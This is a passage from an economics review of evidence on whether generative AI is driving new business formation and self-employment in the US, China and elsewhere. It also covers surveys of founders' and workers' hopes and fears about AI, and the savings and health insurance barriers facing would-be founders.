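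Data Axle's list is also far from complete, with about 90,000 new firms over the five years, while the Census Bureau's projections imply roughly 315,000 new employers in a single year. If software firms enter the directory sooner than others, perhaps because they are easier to find online, the 20% figure is too high. The 3.8% figure is the better guide to the size of the national effect, though the finer data help show where the growth was.

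The 3.8% compares more exposed sectors with less exposed ones, so it isn't an increase in the national total. Suppose the more exposed sectors would have had 230,000 applications a month without AI, about half the national figure. An extra 3.8% is about 8,700 applications, or roughly 2% of the total, provided AI made no difference in the other sectors. The true number is smaller if some of those founders only switched sectors. It is larger if AI also helped people start businesses in the less exposed sectors, such as a plumber who used ChatGPT to understand the paperwork, because those applications narrow the measured difference.

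#### Whether AI caused the difference

The two groups of industries followed the same trend until late 2022 and then diverged, as one would expect if AI were responsible. The result holds when Bena and colleagues leave out 2020, adjust for how badly the pandemic hit each industry, or measure exposure with conversations from Microsoft's Copilot instead of Claude. Among startups that opened in 2023 or later and had enough information online to classify, 43% sold a product built on AI.

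But people who lost their jobs in the technology layoffs of 2022 and 2023 may have started some of the new firms. Marchesi and Tang, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Lower Experimentation Costs for New Entrepreneurs?*, also found more new American firms in industries where AI could help with more of the work. Their data run from late 2021 to the third quarter of 2023, a period that includes the same layoffs, so they can't rule out this explanation.

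In the Data Axle figures, the extra growth in exposed industries was about 25% outside California, Massachusetts and New York, and roughly zero in those three states, where venture capital investors are most active. This pattern fits better with AI helping people who lacked investors and specialist staff nearby than with laid-off programmers causing the boom. Layoffs should have produced strong growth in California too, although some of the programmers could have moved away or worked remotely from elsewhere.

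### Neighborhoods in Chinese cities

Cai and colleagues compared places instead of industries. They divided China into 166,156 hexagons of about five square kilometers each and counted the companies that registered in each from 2021 to 2024, 12.8 million in all. They labeled the 6% of hexagons with at least one AI patent from 2010 to 2019 "high-AI." The patents stand in for the presence of local people who understand AI well enough to use it early. ChatGPT isn't officially available in mainland China, but some people got around the restrictions, and Chinese companies soon released their own chatbots.

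The researchers compared high-AI hexagons with others in the same city and the same quarter, so a city-wide subsidy or recession couldn't produce the result. After ChatGPT came out, high-AI hexagons gained about five more companies per quarter than the others did. Cai and colleagues scale this up to the whole country:

5.038 companies × 10,183 hexagons × 8 quarters = about 410,000 companies

That is 6% of the 6.87 million companies that registered in China after ChatGPT's release.

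The estimate depends heavily on a few very busy areas. Capping extreme values lowered the effect from five companies to 3.7 or 2.5, depending on the method. With 2.5, the same multiplication gives about 205,000 companies, or 3% of the total. But capping could hide real growth in the business districts where AI matters most, so 3% isn't necessarily closer to the truth than the original estimate. Both figures would include any founders who would have started a business anyway but chose an office near AI companies over one a few streets away.

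All of the increase came from small companies, defined as those with registered capital below 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Relative to other hexagons, high-AI hexagons gained 7.7 small companies per quarter and lost 3.1 large ones. Registered capital is the amount owners commit to invest, often over several years, so a "small" company could have more employees than a "large" one. The data also leave out the household businesses that many Chinese shopkeepers and sole traders run, which are the closest equivalent to American nonemployer businesses.

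Cai and colleagues found that founding teams barely changed in size, although they describe AI as a "co-founder." New companies in high-AI areas had 1.4% fewer shareholders and 0.8% fewer executives than they would otherwise have had. First-time founders became more common, particularly in small companies, which suggests that AI mostly made up for beginners' inexperience and seldom replaced a partner.

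A bigger problem is that China abandoned its strict Covid controls in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. Retail gained the most extra companies, and restaurants and entertainment also gained some. A faster recovery in lively office districts could explain this result, though a citywide recovery could not. Cai and colleagues' best answer is that areas strong in non-AI patents had no similar surge, though they too should have recovered from the lockdowns.

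In a January 2026 discussion of Cai and colleagues, the MIT economist Hui Chen questioned whether that comparison was strict enough. Only 6% of hexagons had an AI patent, while the researchers counted a quarter of all hexagons as strong in other patents, so AI patents might simply mark the country's innovation hubs. Chen also estimated that the national shift from large companies to small ones reduced newly registered capital by about 1.2 trillion yuan a year, assuming a small company registers 0.5 million yuan and a large one 2 million. Chen asked whether AI was replacing ambitious startups with marginal ones. However, the shift happened all over China, and the comparison between neighborhoods attributes only part of it to AI.

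### Solo founders on Product Hunt

*Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top*, by Kim, Kang and Song, covers 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new apps and other digital products. The site lists everyone who worked on each product, which let the researchers separate solo founders from teams.

Launches rose 40% between 2022 and 2023. By 2025, solo launches had grown nearly 90% more than team launches since 2022, so if team launches had grown by 20%, solo launches would have more than doubled. This comparison exaggerates AI's effect on the total number of launches, because a designer who once needed a programmer as a partner and now launches alone adds one to the solo count and takes one from the team count. Some people probably did switch from teams to launching alone, since the share of solo founders rose most in fields where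 teams had been the norm, such as financial technology.

The share of solo products that went a year without an update on Product Hunt rose from 95.1% before ChatGPT's release to 97% after it. If solo launches doubled, the number with updates would still have risen, from 4.9 to 6 for every 100 launches before the release. Developers can also improve a product without announcing it on the site. The figures are better evidence that people were trying out more ideas than that they were giving up on more of them.

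Teams' share of Product Hunt's daily top ten, which the site bases on votes, comments and other activity, rose from 50% to 53%, while their share of all products fell by two percentage points. Kim, Kang and Song conclude that AI helps people launch alone but doesn't replace what a team contributes to the best products. That may be right, but the gains went mainly to larger teams, which also have more friends to ask for votes. Solo founders still took 47% of the top ten places. The rankings can't show whether the number of good solo products went up or down, because there are only ten places a day however many good products appear.

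### Whether founders chose to leave their jobs

Bena and colleagues used the LinkedIn profiles of people who started companies between 2020 and 2024 to study whether opportunity or job loss led them to do so. They looked at whether each founder's last employer had been growing or shrinking and whether the founder took a pay cut. They conclude that the founders were responding to opportunity rather than layoffs.

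The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The table shows how founders changed after 2022, in percentage points, before adjusting for field or year.

| Share of founders who | Less exposed fields | More exposed fields |
|---|---|---|
| Came from one of the fastest-growing employers | −4.1 | +0.5 |
| Came from one of the fastest-shrinking employers | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Took a pay cut | +14.8 | +12.7 |

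Founders in exposed fields were hardly more likely than before to come from a growing company. The gap between them and other founders appeared only because founders in other fields became less likely to come from one. Pay cuts became much more common in both groups, but the method measures only differences between the groups, so it doesn't capture that shared increase. After adjustments, founders in exposed fields became an estimated 2.7 percentage points more likely to come from a shrinking company, relative to other founders, though the true figure could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost seven.

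The measures are also indirect. A growing company can lay people off, and people may leave a shrinking one because they want to. The pay figures are estimated from job titles, locations and similar details, so a woman who calls herself chief executive of a one-person company might appear to have a good salary when she has no income. The startups are those listed in Crunchbase, a database that venture capital investors use, which is unlikely to include a laid-off bookkeeper who starts doing the accounts for local restaurants.

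Job loss may have mattered more in the technology sector. Bena and colleagues cite a study of that sector by Bao, Lou and Sun (2025) as a case where AI may have pushed displaced workers to start businesses. Bena and colleagues also find that founders in exposed fields increasingly come from occupations where AI can do much of the work, and acknowledge that disruption in those occupations may have prompted some people to leave. A programmer may see AI as both an opportunity and a threat to her job, and researchers can't tell from her LinkedIn profile which one led her to start a business.

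### How many people the new firms employ

Bena and colleagues found that startups in fields exposed to AI ended their first year with about one employee fewer than they would otherwise have had, a drop of nearly 25% from an average of 4.6. The increase in the number of new firms came entirely from those that started smaller than is usual for their industry.

More firms with fewer employees could mean more jobs or fewer. Putting together the figures so far gives

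1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90

or 10% fewer jobs. Yet Bena and colleagues report that employment in very young firms rose 7.4% in exposed industries, relative to others. The figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different sources. The 25% drop is for Crunchbase startups, many of them in technology, while the 7.4% comes from government employment records that cover ordinary employers too. For the number of jobs, the government records are the better source. But the estimate is uncertain, with a 95% range from about −1% to 17%, so there is some chance that employment didn't rise at all. Average pay in the young firms rose by about 5%, which makes a real increase in hiring more believable, though it could also mean that they hired more senior people.

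Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*. They followed 94,789 American startups that opened between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT. A startup where AI could do all of the staff's tasks would have cut employment by 8%. In the average startup, AI could do about 31% of the tasks, which implies a cut of about 2.5%, or roughly one job for every four startups of average size.

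The people who left were mostly junior. About half of them took around six months longer to find work, and many ended up in lower-paying jobs. Startups with more exposure to AI produced more code, were more likely to reach high sales, and were 21% more likely to get venture capital.

Gupta and colleagues also found 6% more new startups in the places and industries most exposed to AI. The new startups hired about as many people as the older ones had let go, so total startup employment stayed roughly the same. But the mix of jobs changed. The share of managers and senior staff rose by half a percentage point, and in Bena and colleagues' data, software developers rose from 6.6% of startup employees to 11.3%. Someone who loses a junior marketing job at one startup may therefore not qualify for the job that opens at another.

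Together, the two studies give some reason to think that new firms replace jobs lost at slightly older firms, but little reason to expect new firms to hire large numbers of laid-off workers. Neither study covers self-employed people without a payroll, so they can't show how many of those people earn a living.

### From more code to more customers

AI's effect is easiest to measure in software. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that finishes a line of code to agents that work on their own.

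| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With AI tools, developers wrote 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. People may take up an AI tool just as they are about to get busier anyway, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same test on coding tools without AI. Their estimates for the earliest AI tools could also be compared with experiments.

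They explain the drop-off by the work that people still do, such as reviewing the code and deciding what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. For a single stage of the work, with equal weight on each input (an assumption made here to keep the example simple), it implies

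output = (0.5 × code⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1 and AI raises code to 2.8, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise output only to 1.26. A founder who gets ten times as much code from AI still has to test the product and find people who want it, so she won't have ten times as much to sell unless AI takes over that work too.

The increase in apps hasn't brought more users either. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may need more time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for themselves or sell to other businesses, where a small firm might do well with few users.

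Investors seem to have noticed that AI products are easy to copy. Impink and Wright, in *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, found that software startups using generative AI to develop products raised 15% less money than similar startups that didn't, especially in markets with many other AI users. But startups aiming at broad markets raised 30% more if they adopted AI within six months of its release. Gupta and colleagues found that startups more exposed to AI got more funding, but they measured exposure by how much of the staff's work AI could do, whether or not the startup used AI in its products. Both findings can be true, because a company can benefit from cheaper work while gaining no advantage from a feature that all its competitors have.

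### AI advice for business owners in Kenya

The only randomized experiment among these studies took place in Kenya. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 entrepreneurs and gave a randomly chosen group access to a business assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The experiment lasted five months.

On average, the researchers couldn't detect any effect on revenue or profit. But in the version published in *Management Science*, they report that business owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they followed.

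Noy and Zhang found the reverse with writing tasks, where ChatGPT helped the weakest writers most. A chatbot can fix a clumsy paragraph without the writer knowing what was wrong with it. But a shop owner who gets ten reasonable suggestions from it, such as cutting prices or advertising more, still has to know which ones suit her shop. In China, much of the growth in small companies came from first-time founders, who have the least experience with such choices.

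The participants already had businesses, so the experiment can't show whether AI leads people to start one. The results for the two groups are less certain than the overall result because each is based on only part of the sample. Newer models give better advice than GPT-4 did and can carry out some of it themselves. That would help owners who know what to do but lack the time, though it would also let owners who pick the wrong suggestion act on it faster.

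### Reliance on a few AI suppliers

Few of the new companies make their own AI. Bena and colleagues used AI to classify startups from their websites and other online information. Among startups selling AI products, they estimated that 44% relied heavily on other companies' models, 51% combined such models with substantial software or data of their own, and 5% relied little on them.

These figures cover startups that sell AI products, not businesses that only use AI, such as a bakery that writes its menu with a chatbot. More than half of the startups had too little information online to be classified. The rest may have overstated how original their technology was, in which case their true reliance would be even higher.

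Bena and colleagues also searched for startups that used AI in their own operations. They investigated 9,400 closely and found solid evidence of AI use for only 13%. Most users probably went undetected, since 60% of the founders in Gusto's survey said they had used AI to get started. Of the mentions that named a tool, 49% were of an OpenAI product and 22% were of an Anthropic product.

The study doesn't measure how hard it would be for these startups to switch suppliers. But if all the leading suppliers raised prices together, most of the startups would have no alternative except models they could run themselves.

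### What happened after the data end

Much of this evidence is about AI that is already out of date. The experiment in Kenya used a model from 2023. The data on Chinese companies and on the founders Bena and colleagues studied stop at the end of 2024. Bena and colleagues' application figures stop in April 2025, a few months into the latest climb in American applications. The Product Hunt data run to July 2025.

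The tools have improved a great deal since then. In Demirer and colleagues' study, which runs into 2026, the earliest coding tools raised the number of commits by 40%, and the full set, including agents that work alone, raised it by 180%. If better tools also make it easier to start a business, the older studies underestimate today's effect.

*Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) uses newer data, covering American business applications up to March 2026. The link between an industry's exposure to AI and its growth in applications appeared in early 2023, faded by early 2024, then came back and kept growing. This fits the idea that AI had a modest effect at first and a larger one as it improved and more people adopted it. It also suggests that some of the growth in 2023, on which the older studies depend heavily, was temporary. Gallacher can't rule out another cause in the same industries.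 The weak job market of 2025 and 2026 is an obvious candidate, since it may have hit office workers in exposed industries hardest.

Lower costs might produce more businesses that fail quickly, or more experiments that eventually lead to a big success. More recent data on applications can't show which, because it takes years to tell these apart. Bena and colleagues counted a startup's employees at the end of its first year, and Kim, Kang and Song checked each product for updates for at most a year. People who started businesses with coding agents in late 2025 did so too recently to appear in any of the figures on founders' previous jobs, pay cuts or first employees.

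## Who hopes to start a business with AI and who fears losing work

Interviews and surveys can provide some information about what founders hoped for or feared, while counts of new firms provide little. The largest set of interviews comes from Anthropic, which interviewed its own customers. They are an unusual group, but they discussed their hopes and fears in the same conversation.

### What Claude's users want and fear

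For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with an account to let Claude interview them. *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers the 80,508 people in 159 countries who agreed. Claude asked what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had taken a step toward it, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. Anthropic then used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

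About 7,000 people (8.7%) mainly wanted help building or running a business. One had owned a butcher shop in Chile for more than 20 years, had touched a computer only two or three times, and was starting a new venture with AI. Another 9.7% mainly wanted financial independence, and some of them hoped to reach it by building a business. Jobs and the economy were the second most common worry (22.3%), after AI's unreliability (26.7%).

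Claude gave each person a single main hope but counted every worry they raised, an average of 2.3 each, so these figures don't show that fear of job loss is more common than the hope of starting a business. Someone who mainly wanted an easier job but also wanted to open a shop would not be counted in the 8.7%.

Anthropic also counted everyone who mentioned economic gain or loss anywhere in the interview, which is a fairer comparison. By that count, 28% said AI could improve their economic position and 18% feared it would displace workers. Most of those who were hopeful had already seen some benefit, while most of those who were afraid were talking about the future.

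Anthropic's figures show a fair amount of overlap between the hopeful and the fearful on this subject, although it says that they "diverge", which could suggest that they are different people. If the hope and the fear were unrelated, about 5% of people would mention both (28% of 18%). Across five such pairs, Anthropic found that people mentioned both sides 1.6 to 3 times as often as chance would predict. The economic pair had the weakest link, so about 8% of people should mention both (1.6 × 5%).

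| | Feared displacement | Didn't mention it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoped for economic gain | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Didn't mention it | 10% | 62% | 72% |
| Total | 18% | 82% | 100% |

Nearly half of those who feared losing work (8 of 18) also hoped to gain, compared with about a quarter of everyone else (20 of 82). Some of this link may exist because talkative people mention more hopes and more fears. But the interviews don't support the idea that people who hope to start a business and people who fear losing work are separate groups.

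Worry about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how people felt about AI overall, even though more people complained about unreliability. This worry was more common in North America (25%) than in sub-Saharan Africa (18%), where people were more positive about AI and more likely to hope it would help them start a business. These patterns don't prove that economic worry makes people dislike AI, because Claude rated both from the same transcript, and a gloomy tone could have affected both ratings.

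The interviews can't represent the public. Everyone in them used Claude and volunteered to talk about it, and two-thirds viewed AI positively. Interviewees also described their hopes before Claude asked about their fears. People who didn't mention a worry may still have had it. When YouGov showed Americans a list of harms for Anthropic's other survey, 64% said they were worried about job loss, nearly three times the share who raised jobs or the economy in the interviews.

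### Employees, freelancers and people with side projects

Fear of displacement was similar across different kinds of workers, but some were much more likely than others to describe real economic gains from AI. Among entrepreneurs, small-business owners and others who worked independently, 47% described such gains, compared with 14% of people employed by institutions. The share was highest among employees with side projects, at 58%.

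The difference makes sense if independent workers keep more of what AI saves them. A web designer who charges $2,000 for a site and finishes in half the time can take on a second client, while a salaried designer who speeds up just as much may only get more work for the same salary. But people whose AI-assisted businesses failed may have stopped using Claude before the interviews, so the true share of independent workers who benefit is probably below 47%.

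AI doesn't always benefit freelancers, whose clients can use the same tools. Among freelance writers, artists and other creative workers, 23% had already benefited from AI and 17% already felt less secure because of it.

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that the quarter of people in the most exposed occupations mentioned AI threatening their own role three times as often as the quarter in the least exposed. This finding is compatible with the small differences between kinds of workers, because those figures also included worry about other people's jobs.

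People early in their careers were more worried than senior workers. Among respondents who identified who benefited from their higher productivity, 60% of early-career workers named themselves, compared with 80% of senior workers. Among people whom AI had not slowed down, those who reported the biggest increases in speed were the most likely to feel threatened.

Some people in low-paid jobs were using AI to try something new. A delivery driver was starting an online shop with Claude, and a landscaper was building a music app. The interviews don't show whether either project made money.

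Anthropic has since surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to how they use the chatbot. Ten percent thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the usual rate of job loss in the US, and 38% of those (fewer than 4% of all respondents) gave AI as a reason. Respondents were more worried about others, and over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing their job above 60%.

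People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic than other users about what AI would do to their pay and job security, which may be partly because enthusiasts are more willing to delegate. Delegating a task isn't the same as doing it faster, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews, where the people who sped up most felt most threatened.

Claude users talk about starting a business most at weekends, when job applications drop. Many of these would-be founders probably have jobs, since people without one have little reason to wait for the weekend, though the timing is only a small clue.

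### Owners of existing small businesses

Large firms have so far adopted AI faster than small ones, even though it might help small firms compete with them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. From December 2025 to May 2026, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) estimates that 18% of American firms use AI and that those firms have 32% of the employees.

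Other surveys of small firms find much higher use. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms*, 46% of businesses with 1 to 499 employees said that they or their staff used AI, and a third had no plans to use it. The Federal Reserve's question isn't limited to the past two weeks, and its 6,525 respondents were not a random sample. Wording makes a large difference. When the Census Bureau began asking about AI in "any business function" rather than only in producing goods or services, the share of firms reporting use rose from 10% to 17%. The bureau's figures are the better guide to how common AI is, though they leave out businesses with no employees.

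One-person businesses are less likely than employers to use AI. But according to the San Francisco Fed's *Small Business and AI* (2026), solo owners who use AI are more likely than employers who use it to call it very important to what they sell, and more likely to have cut their spending on outside services. This supports the argument that AI can replace help a small business used to pay for, though much of that help came from other small businesses.

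#### What owners say AI has done for them

Owners who use AI mostly like it. *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire* (Fwu and Cosar, 2026) reports on 750 owners and managers of small firms with employees. Among those using AI, 54% said it had mostly improved how long tasks take, and only 3% to 4% saw mostly negative effects on their employees' speed, work quality or ability to take on harder tasks. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses*, 93% of 1,256 owners said AI had helped their business, but all the owners surveyed had joined the bank's training program, so they were probably more ambitious than most.

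These are opinions. TechInformed's *Small businesses report AI-related changes to roles and workload* makes this point about the Chamber's surveys, which didn't ask for measurements of output or hours before and after businesses adopted AI. In the Federal Reserve Banks' survey, 71% of users said AI had made them more productive, but only 31% said it had increased sales. Owners may be spending the time they save on things other than selling, or their competitors may have become faster too.

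Most small-business owners who use AI report no change in labor costs so far. But among firms with fewer than ten employees, more reported a decrease than an increase, according to the San Francisco Fed. Among firms of all sizes whose staff numbers had changed because of AI, the median change was a loss of one employee. In a café with four workers, that would be a quarter of the staff. The owner may see the saving as what keeps the café open, but the worker who leaves has lost a job to AI. In Britain, too, employers are more hopeful about AI than workers are.

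#### What owners fear

Business owners can lose customers to AI much as employees can lose jobs. In a survey by the printing company UPrinting, published by the Texas television station KVIA, 25% of business owners said they had lost business in the past year because customers used AI instead of paying for their services. The figure doesn't show how much business they lost, and owners can't always tell why a customer left. But it is consistent with the Federal Reserve's finding that solo owners were buying fewer outside services.

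Among small employers using AI, 73% told the Chamber that it had affected customers' expectations and behavior. Customers might now expect an instant reply, for example, or get their answer from a chatbot and never visit the firm's website. The answers don't show whether the changes were welcome.

Some owners also feel they must spend money on AI to keep up. PPC Land's *One in three small business owners raided personal savings* describes a survey of 241 owners by Clarify Capital, a lender. Because of their competitors, 37% of the owners felt some pressure to borrow for AI, as did 55% of those in financial services. The owners surveyed spent an average of $10,600 a year on AI, and 33% had used personal funds. A lender has an interest in reporting a need for loans, and a few heavy spenders could account for much of the average. Still, a founder who expects to pay only for a chatbot subscription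 may find that her rivals are spending far more.

Other owners don't want to use AI. Sanchez-Moyano, Holmes and Simms (2026), in *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, read more than 8,500 written answers from autumn 2024. One owner called AI "super creepy" and said that customers wanted a human. A graphic artist didn't plan to use AI but noted that software makers were building it into the artist's tools anyway, and feared it would ruin the industry. Avoiding AI may help some of these businesses, since a shop can attract customers by offering the human service that its competitors have dropped.

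### Whether losing a job, or fearing it, leads people to start businesses

Losing a job leads some people to start a business. *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025) studies this with Canadian tax records from 2001 to 2021, which link workers to their employers and to any business they own. It looks at mass layoffs, in which a company lets many people go at once, because these depend less on any one worker's ability or wish to leave. Workers who lost their jobs this way became more likely to start a business, and they also suffered large and lasting wage losses.

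The economists then compared these founders with similar people who had chosen to start the same type of business, in the same industry and year. The laid-off founders did better than this second group if they worked for themselves without setting up a company, but worse if they set one up. d’Astous and colleagues think this is because a company takes more money and skill, which people who never planned to start one often lack. They think need, meanwhile, gives laid-off founders a strong reason to make a simple business pay. Another possible reason is that many people who choose to start a simple business run it alongside a job and put in fewer hours.

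The result is encouraging for someone who has just lost a job and wants to freelance. But it compares her with other freelancers, so she could do better than most of them and still earn less than she did as an employee. Founders who set up companies did better if more of their former coworkers had experience running a business. Their rank at their old employer made no significant difference.

Fear can have a similar effect before anyone loses a job. d'Astous and colleagues cite research by Hou and others (2025), who found that a higher risk of unemployment can lead employees to start businesses, and that those businesses do no worse as a result. They also cite Gottlieb and others (2022), who found that stronger job protection led more people to start high-quality firms. Both findings can be true because people with insecure jobs have less to lose by leaving, and people with a guaranteed job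 to return to risk less by starting a business.

#### The evidence since ChatGPT

The Canadian records end before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether fear of AI has the same effect. The best recent American figures come from *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), Senate subcommittee testimony by a labor economist at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. In the ten occupations most exposed to AI, which include accountants and management consultants, the number of self-employed people without staff rose 20% between 2022–2023 and 2025. In the ten least exposed, such as roofers and dining room attendants, it hardly changed.

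Business applications followed a similar pattern. From early 2024 to early 2026, applications for businesses that showed no signs of hiring rose 26.8% in four sectors exposed to AI and fell 0.4% in construction and wholesale trade. Applications for businesses likely to hire fell 6.4% in the exposed sectors. The comparison group has only two sectors, so something specific to construction or wholesale trade could have affected the result.

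Job losses do not seem to explain the growth in self-employment, because unemployment has not risen most in the occupations most exposed to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. Unemployment rose at least as much among roofers and dining room attendants, who are less exposed, as among consultants, but few roofers or attendants became self-employed.

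This suggests that unemployment doesn't fully explain the growth, though job loss may still contribute. A consultant who loses her job and immediately starts freelancing never appears in the unemployment figures. Consultants can also start working for themselves more easily than dining room attendants can, so equal job losses would produce more new businesses among consultants. Palagashvili doesn't claim that AI caused the growth, and notes that researchers can't tell from federal household surveys whether someone became self-employed because of a good opportunity or because employers weren't hiring.

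In one occupation, management consulting, the share of people who work alone rose from 5.6% in 2022–2023 to 7.0% in early 2026, while the occupation as a whole kept growing. The increase seems more likely to come from consultants choosing to leave their firms, or firms choosing to hire freelancers, than from a collapse in demand.

#### What founders and jobseekers say

Few founders in Gusto's survey said they had started a business because they lost a job, although half wanted financial stability or an asset for the future. Bena and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to study founders' previous jobs, but this evidence is too indirect to establish why they started businesses. Any study that looks only for layoffs would miss people who still have a job but no longer trust it to last.

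Surveys of people who are short of work suggest a much stronger push toward starting a business, but they measure intentions. BriefGlance's *From Layoff to Launch* (2026) reports on a January survey of more than 1,200 underemployed Americans by LegalZoom, which sells legal services to new businesses. In that survey, 62% said they were somewhat or very likely to start a business within a year. If 62% of the roughly seven million unemployed Americans did so, there would be more than four million founders, even without counting people who want more hours. Americans filed fewer than six million business applications in total in the year to March, so many of the respondents who said they were likely to start a business probably won't.

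Long job searches seem to lead some people to start businesses. Traders Union's *U.S. workers turn to startups* describes Robin Peppers Daniel, whom the bank Wells Fargo laid off in April 2025. She has since cut back on job applications and is putting the time into businesses of her own, in web design and skincare. By March 2026, more than a quarter of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, up from about 18% three years earlier. Daniel's case shows why "push" and "pull" are hard to separate, since a bad job market can make someone look for an opportunity that already existed.

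There is good evidence that job loss leads some people into self-employment, but weaker evidence that fear of AI is now doing so on a large scale. Researchers could test the second claim by asking workers how worried they are about AI, then tracking who starts a business over several years.

### Whether the people at risk could start a business

The prospect of new businesses is a better answer to the fear of job loss if the people who lose work can start firms themselves. Experienced professionals are fairly well placed to do so. A 45-year-old accountant whose employer replaces her with AI knows the work, can check what a chatbot produces and may have clients who would follow her.

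People at the start of their careers worry more, and their jobs show the clearest signs of damage. In *AI and Returns to Experience in Entrepreneurship*, Yan and Zhou (2026) used LinkedIn job histories up to 2019 to study an earlier wave of AI that began with a breakthrough in 2012. That wave had almost no effect on how many people started firms overall. But among people with research experience, working in an industry with high exposure to AI raised the yearly chance of founding a firm by 58%. The effect was largest for those with 5 to 14 years of expertise.

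Chatbots are much easier to use than the AI of 2012, so experience may matter less now. First-time founders account for much of the growth in small companies in China, and young founders in Gusto's survey were the most likely to say they needed AI to get started. Still, a graduate who never gets a first job misses the chance to learn a trade, find clients and meet coworkers who have run businesses. d'Astous and colleagues mention a study of graduates from elite American colleges who entered the job market in a recession and founded successful firms, but those graduates had advantages that most jobseekers lack.

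#### Savings

A founder who lives on $3,500 a month and takes eight months to find enough clients needs $28,000 or another source of income, however cheap the software is. One Nigerian entrepreneur told Anthropic's interviewer about living "hand to mouth" with no savings, and hoped AI might help break that cycle.

Owners also put their own money at risk after they open. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026) reports that 64% of one-person businesses used the owner's personal funds to deal with financial problems, compared with 54% of small employers. One-person businesses were also less likely to be profitable. Among small employers with debt, 59% had given a personal guarantee, so the lender can pursue the owner if the business can't pay.

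People with savings can survive a bad year and try again. A warehouse clerk without savings may be just as capable and willing to take risks, but one slow winter could close the business. The low-paid workers in Anthropic's interviews who were building something on the side had partly solved this problem by keeping their wages while they tried, but they would lose that option if they lost their jobs.

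#### Health insurance

Many working Americans get health insurance through an employer, so leaving a job can mean paying for it themselves. In the earlier example about starting a business, AI left the founder only $3,000 a year better off than her salary, and her own insurance could easily cost more than that. The Canadian founders whom d'Astous and colleagues studied faced less of this problem because Canada's public system covers most medical care. Laid-off Americans might therefore be less likely than laid-off Canadians to start businesses.

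Most young Americans can stay on a parent's health insurance until they turn 26, which makes it easier for them to start a business. Getting insurance is a greater obstacle for a 50-year-old with a chronic illness, even if she has more experience and savings.

Palagashvili wants benefits to follow workers from one job or client to the next. Ten states have passed laws that let companies pay into an account owned by an independent worker, and the payments alone don't make the worker an employee. The laws don't require companies to contribute, and they don't help a founder who has no clients yet.

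#### Whether hearing about the opportunity reduces fear

Even people who could start a business may still worry about losing their jobs. Only 46% of self-employed Americans have a quality job as defined by the American Job Quality Study, according to Traders Union. Someone who values a steady income or the company of coworkers could reasonably see self-employment as a poor substitute.

Much of the public's worry is also about other people. A programmer may be confident that he could sell his own app and still fear for his sister, who works in a call center, or for their town. Telling him how easy it has become to start a company would do little to ease that fear.

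To test whether the argument calms anyone, researchers could tell a random half of a group of workers about people who have built businesses with AI, then compare how worried the two halves are a month later. The examples would need to include ordinary businesses and failures, since stories about a few millionaires could raise hopes without giving people an accurate idea of their own chances.

Experiments on related questions suggest that hope and fear could rise together. Noy and Zhang found that people who tried ChatGPT became both more excited and more concerned. When Lergetporer and colleagues told German workers how easily machines could do their jobs, the workers became more worried and more willing to train. Neither experiment mentioned starting a business, but a worker who learned that AI could run most of a small firm might decide to open one and also fear losing her current job.
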